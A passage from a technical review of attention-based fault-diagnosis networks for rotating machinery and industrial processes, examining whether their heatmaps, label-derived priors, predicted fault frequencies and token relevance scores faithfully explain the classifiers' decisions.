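Du and colleagues judge whether a diagnosis is credible by measuring the distance between a recording's mask and the average mask of each class. In one test at a new speed, the masks of outer-race recordings didn't clearly match any class, yet the network labelled the recordings correctly. They explain that the later network makes the final decision. For the same reason, a mask that matches its class can't prove that the decision relied on the mask.

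### Sparse and uncertain weights

A designer can also constrain the weights without naming the features. *Attention-Guided Multifeature Fusion Convolutional Network for Machinery Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses variational self-attention, which treats the weights as uncertain quantities, and adds a constraint that favours sparse weights. The paper's heatmaps concentrate on impulsive segments. Sparsity makes a map easier to read, but impacts have high energy, so the signal-energy objection still applies. A weight of exactly zero would be more informative if the segment's content had no other route to the classifier.

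In *Towards trustworthy rotating machinery fault diagnosis via attention uncertainty in transformer*, Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2023) learn a probability distribution for the attention weights. They use it to separate uncertainty due to the model's limited knowledge from uncertainty due to noisy data, and they test the method on three kinds of data unlike the training set. A wide distribution is a reason for an engineer not to read much into one heatmap. Even when the distribution is narrow, which shows that the model assigns a weight consistently, later layers may not use that weight.

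Variational training can create a weak link between a weight and its use. A typical objective is

L = average of [−log p(y | x, α)] + KL(q(α | x) ‖ p(α))

where x is the recording, y its correct label and α the weights. The prior p(α) describes the weights before the model sees the recording, and q(α | x) describes them afterwards. The average runs over weights drawn from q. The first term penalises wrong diagnoses, and the second penalises weights that depart from the prior.

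In a model with a separate gate for each band and a fixed prior, a gate can't improve the first term of the training objective if later layers ignore its band, so the second term pulls the gate back to the prior. A gate that departs from the prior has therefore probably helped the model during training, though it may not matter for the recording at hand. The argument is weaker when the model also learns the prior, as in the work by Xiao and colleagues, because the prior can then move with the weights.

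### A prior computed from the labels

In *Improving Accuracy and Interpretability of CNN-Based Fault Diagnosis through an Attention Mechanism*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built prior knowledge about the Tennessee Eastman process into a convolutional network. They measured the Pearson correlation between each fault category and each process variable to form a category-attribute correlation matrix. Two attention layers bring this matrix into the network's feature maps.

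For a category that is either present or absent, the correlation with a variable is

r = (m₁ − m₀) √(p(1 − p)) / s

where m₁ and m₀ are the variable's averages with and without the fault, p is the share of samples with the fault, and s is the variable's standard deviation over all samples. The weight thus has a clear meaning, which is how strongly the variable's average shifts when the fault is present.

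This prior can miss an important variable. In Fault 11, the cooling water temperature varies randomly, and the valve may move more than usual while its average position stays the same. The correlation is then zero, even though the valve's movement is the clearest sign of the fault.

The network detected 98.46% of samples correctly on average. It also detected most samples of three faults that many methods miss: 93.08% for Fault 3 (compared with 18.75% for an older statistical method), 95.24% for Fault 9 (compared with 12.13%) and 92.33% for Fault 15 (compared with 23.25%).

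To show that the model is interpretable, the team displayed its feature maps layer by layer. Stripes that stand for the prior knowledge became clearer after each attention layer, and the team took this as a sign that the network had absorbed the knowledge. The difficulty is that the knowledge came from the labels:

1. The labels determine which variables correlate with a fault.
2. The attention layers strengthen those variables.
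3. The feature maps show that those variables are strong.

The last step would follow even if the classifier ignored the stripes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using label information in the prior "leads to some irrationality" and suggest using unsupervised outlier detection instead. They also call for quantitative measures of interpretability in place of pictures.

Using labels in the matrix doesn't by itself invalidate the accuracy, provided that the matrix comes only from training data, because every supervised classifier learns from labels. But it does make the explanation circular. One way to test this would be to assign the correlations to the wrong variables, retrain the network and check the stripes. If they moved to the wrong variables while accuracy stayed the same, they would reflect the matrix and not what the diagnosis needs. Using outlier scores instead would remove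 the labels from the prior, but an outlier can also be a symptom, or something that the classifier doesn't use.

### Connecting the weight to the decision

The simplest way to close the gap is to put a linear classifier directly on the gated features. The score of class c is then

S(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(c, k) gₖ xₖ

where xₖ is the strength of band k, gₖ its gate, w(c, k) the classifier's weight and b(c) a constant. Each term is exactly one band's contribution. In the two-band example, weights of 0.5 and 2 would give contributions of 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.9 × 2 = 3.6, so the 2 to 4 kHz band would supply nearly all of the score. To explain why the network chose one class over another, an engineer would use the difference between the two classes' weights.

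The explanation is the whole product, not the gate alone. It also requires that each xₖ come from a single band. If earlier layers mix the bands, the linear classifier's inputs no longer correspond to named bands, even though the network's inputs do. If each gate also depends only on its own band, removing a band changes only that band's term.

A linear classifier can't represent cases where two bands matter only in combination. A more flexible design gives each band its own small network and adds up the resulting scores, which allows complex processing within a band while keeping the contributions separate. It can't represent combinations of bands either, so the designer would need to measure the loss of accuracy. FaithLog instead rewards dependence on the top-ranked event during training, but doesn't guarantee it.

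Neither approach proves the physics claim. A linear score could depend on the 2 to 4 kHz band because the model has overfitted to the resonance of one test rig.

### Predicting a frequency that theory can check

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds physical quantities to the output instead of labelling the attention weights. For each recording, its network, DENet, gives a fault label, a characteristic frequency in hertz and a map of likely impact locations. An engineer can compare the frequency with the value calculated from the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed.

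During training, the target frequency is the theoretical value for the labelled fault, or the shaft frequency for a healthy bearing. At a single speed, the network could learn one frequency per label. To discourage this, the team stretched or compressed half the training signals in time, by factors between 0.8 and 1.25, and adjusted their target frequencies to match.

On fault recordings from Paderborn University, made at one speed, the average error was 6.17 Hz. The theoretical frequencies are 76.32 Hz for the outer race and 123.68 Hz for the inner race. A small error here does not show that the network measures anything, because looking up the theoretical frequency for each of its predicted labels would have given an average error of about 1 Hz. Recordings from Jiangnan University at three mixed speeds give better evidence. The error on these was 6.10 Hz, compared with 9.37 Hz for the best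 constant for each class, so the output contains some information about speed.

The difference between the predicted frequency and the theoretical value for the predicted fault helps identify mistakes. The table shows the results for fault predictions on the Paderborn recordings.

| Difference from theory | Predictions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 Hz | 14,315 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 5–10 Hz | 1,720 | 9 | 0.52% |
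| 10–20 Hz | 658 | 11 | 1.67% |
| Over 20 Hz | 1,339 | 205 | 15.31% |

The classifier's own confidence separated correct from incorrect diagnoses slightly better than the frequency difference did, with an AUROC of 0.983 compared with 0.970. On the Jiangnan recordings the gap was wider, 0.969 compared with 0.871. The frequency difference still helped identify errors among Paderborn fault predictions with over 99% confidence, where 7 of 905 were wrong when the difference exceeded 10 Hz, compared with 7 of 15,960 when it was smaller. This check covers only fault predictions, so it can't detect the 182 faults that the network labelled healthy. For most missed inner-race faults, the predicted frequency also moved towards the healthy value.

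The network computes the label and the frequency in separate branches from the same internal features. The label therefore doesn't depend on the predicted frequency, and deleting the frequency branch after training would leave every label unchanged. Training without that branch gave an accuracy of 98.54%, compared with 98.68% for the full network, a difference within the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues make no causal claim and note that an ambiguous signal may cause errors in both branches.

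The impact map is no more closely tied to the classifier's decision. Its training labels come from an algorithm that marks peaks in the signal's envelope, so the map learns to find high-amplitude moments, which also occur in healthy bearings. The team says the map does not show fault-specific periodicity.

A designer could make the frequency part of the decision by choosing the label from it. An output of 74.63 Hz, for instance, would give an outer-race label because it is closer to the outer-race value than to the inner-race value or the 25 Hz shaft frequency. But this would not show that the network had measured the time between impacts. Each Paderborn input lasts 16 milliseconds, or about 1.2 intervals between outer-race impacts. Chen and colleagues presume that the network uses other cues, such as how quickly the ringing fades.

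The framework also uses a language model to turn these outputs into maintenance reports. With detailed prompts, 10% to 12% of reports contained unsupported claims, and fine-tuning reduced this to 2%. A report can correctly state that the frequency supports the diagnosis, but this may not describe how the classifier reached it.

### Scoring patch tokens against fault frequencies

*Multi-Wavelet Fusion Transformer with Token-to-Spectrum Traceback* (2026) measures agreement with physics for a transformer called MBT-XAI. Three types of wavelet turn each signal into three time-frequency images, and an SE-style module weights features from these images. The transformer then divides the result into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and represents each patch as a token, zᵢ. The relevance of patch i to class c is

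rᵢ = max(0, Σₖ zᵢₖ ∂y(c)/∂zᵢₖ)

where y(c) is the class score. This multiplies the token's activations by the score's sensitivity to them, so it comes closer to measuring dependence than an attention weight does. A token can still carry information from other patches, because attention has mixed them.

The team compared the highlighted areas with bands around the theoretical fault frequency and its lower multiples. The average overlap (intersection over union) was 80.21%, and the highlighted areas covered 91.70% of the expected bands. Accuracy was 98.13% with noise as strong as the signal, compared with 96.28% for a version that stacked the three wavelet images without the module's adaptive weighting.

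The overlap is hard to reconcile with the team's description of the maps, in which relevance for inner-race faults lies mainly in the high-frequency resonance bands where a bearing rings. The expected bands are much lower. For the Case Western bearing, the inner-race frequency is about 162 Hz and its next two multiples are 324 and 486 Hz, while the ringing is above 3 kHz. A network that relied correctly on the ringing should score poorly against these bands, so a high overlap doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. The score also depends on the width of the bands and the threshold for counting a point as highlighted.

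Of these designs, only MBT-XAI has results from both deletion and insertion tests. Performance fell rapidly when the team removed the most relevant areas, and confidence rose rapidly when it restored them to a blank input. This is the most direct evidence here that a network uses what its explanation highlights, but the team needs to compare the curves with those for random and loudest-first orders before attributing the effect to the relevance scores. The tests evaluated the gradient-based token scores, not the module's weights on the three wavelets. Those weights stayed broadly stable across noise levels, with the same wavelet consistently ranked highest, so they do little to explain why one recording received a particular label.
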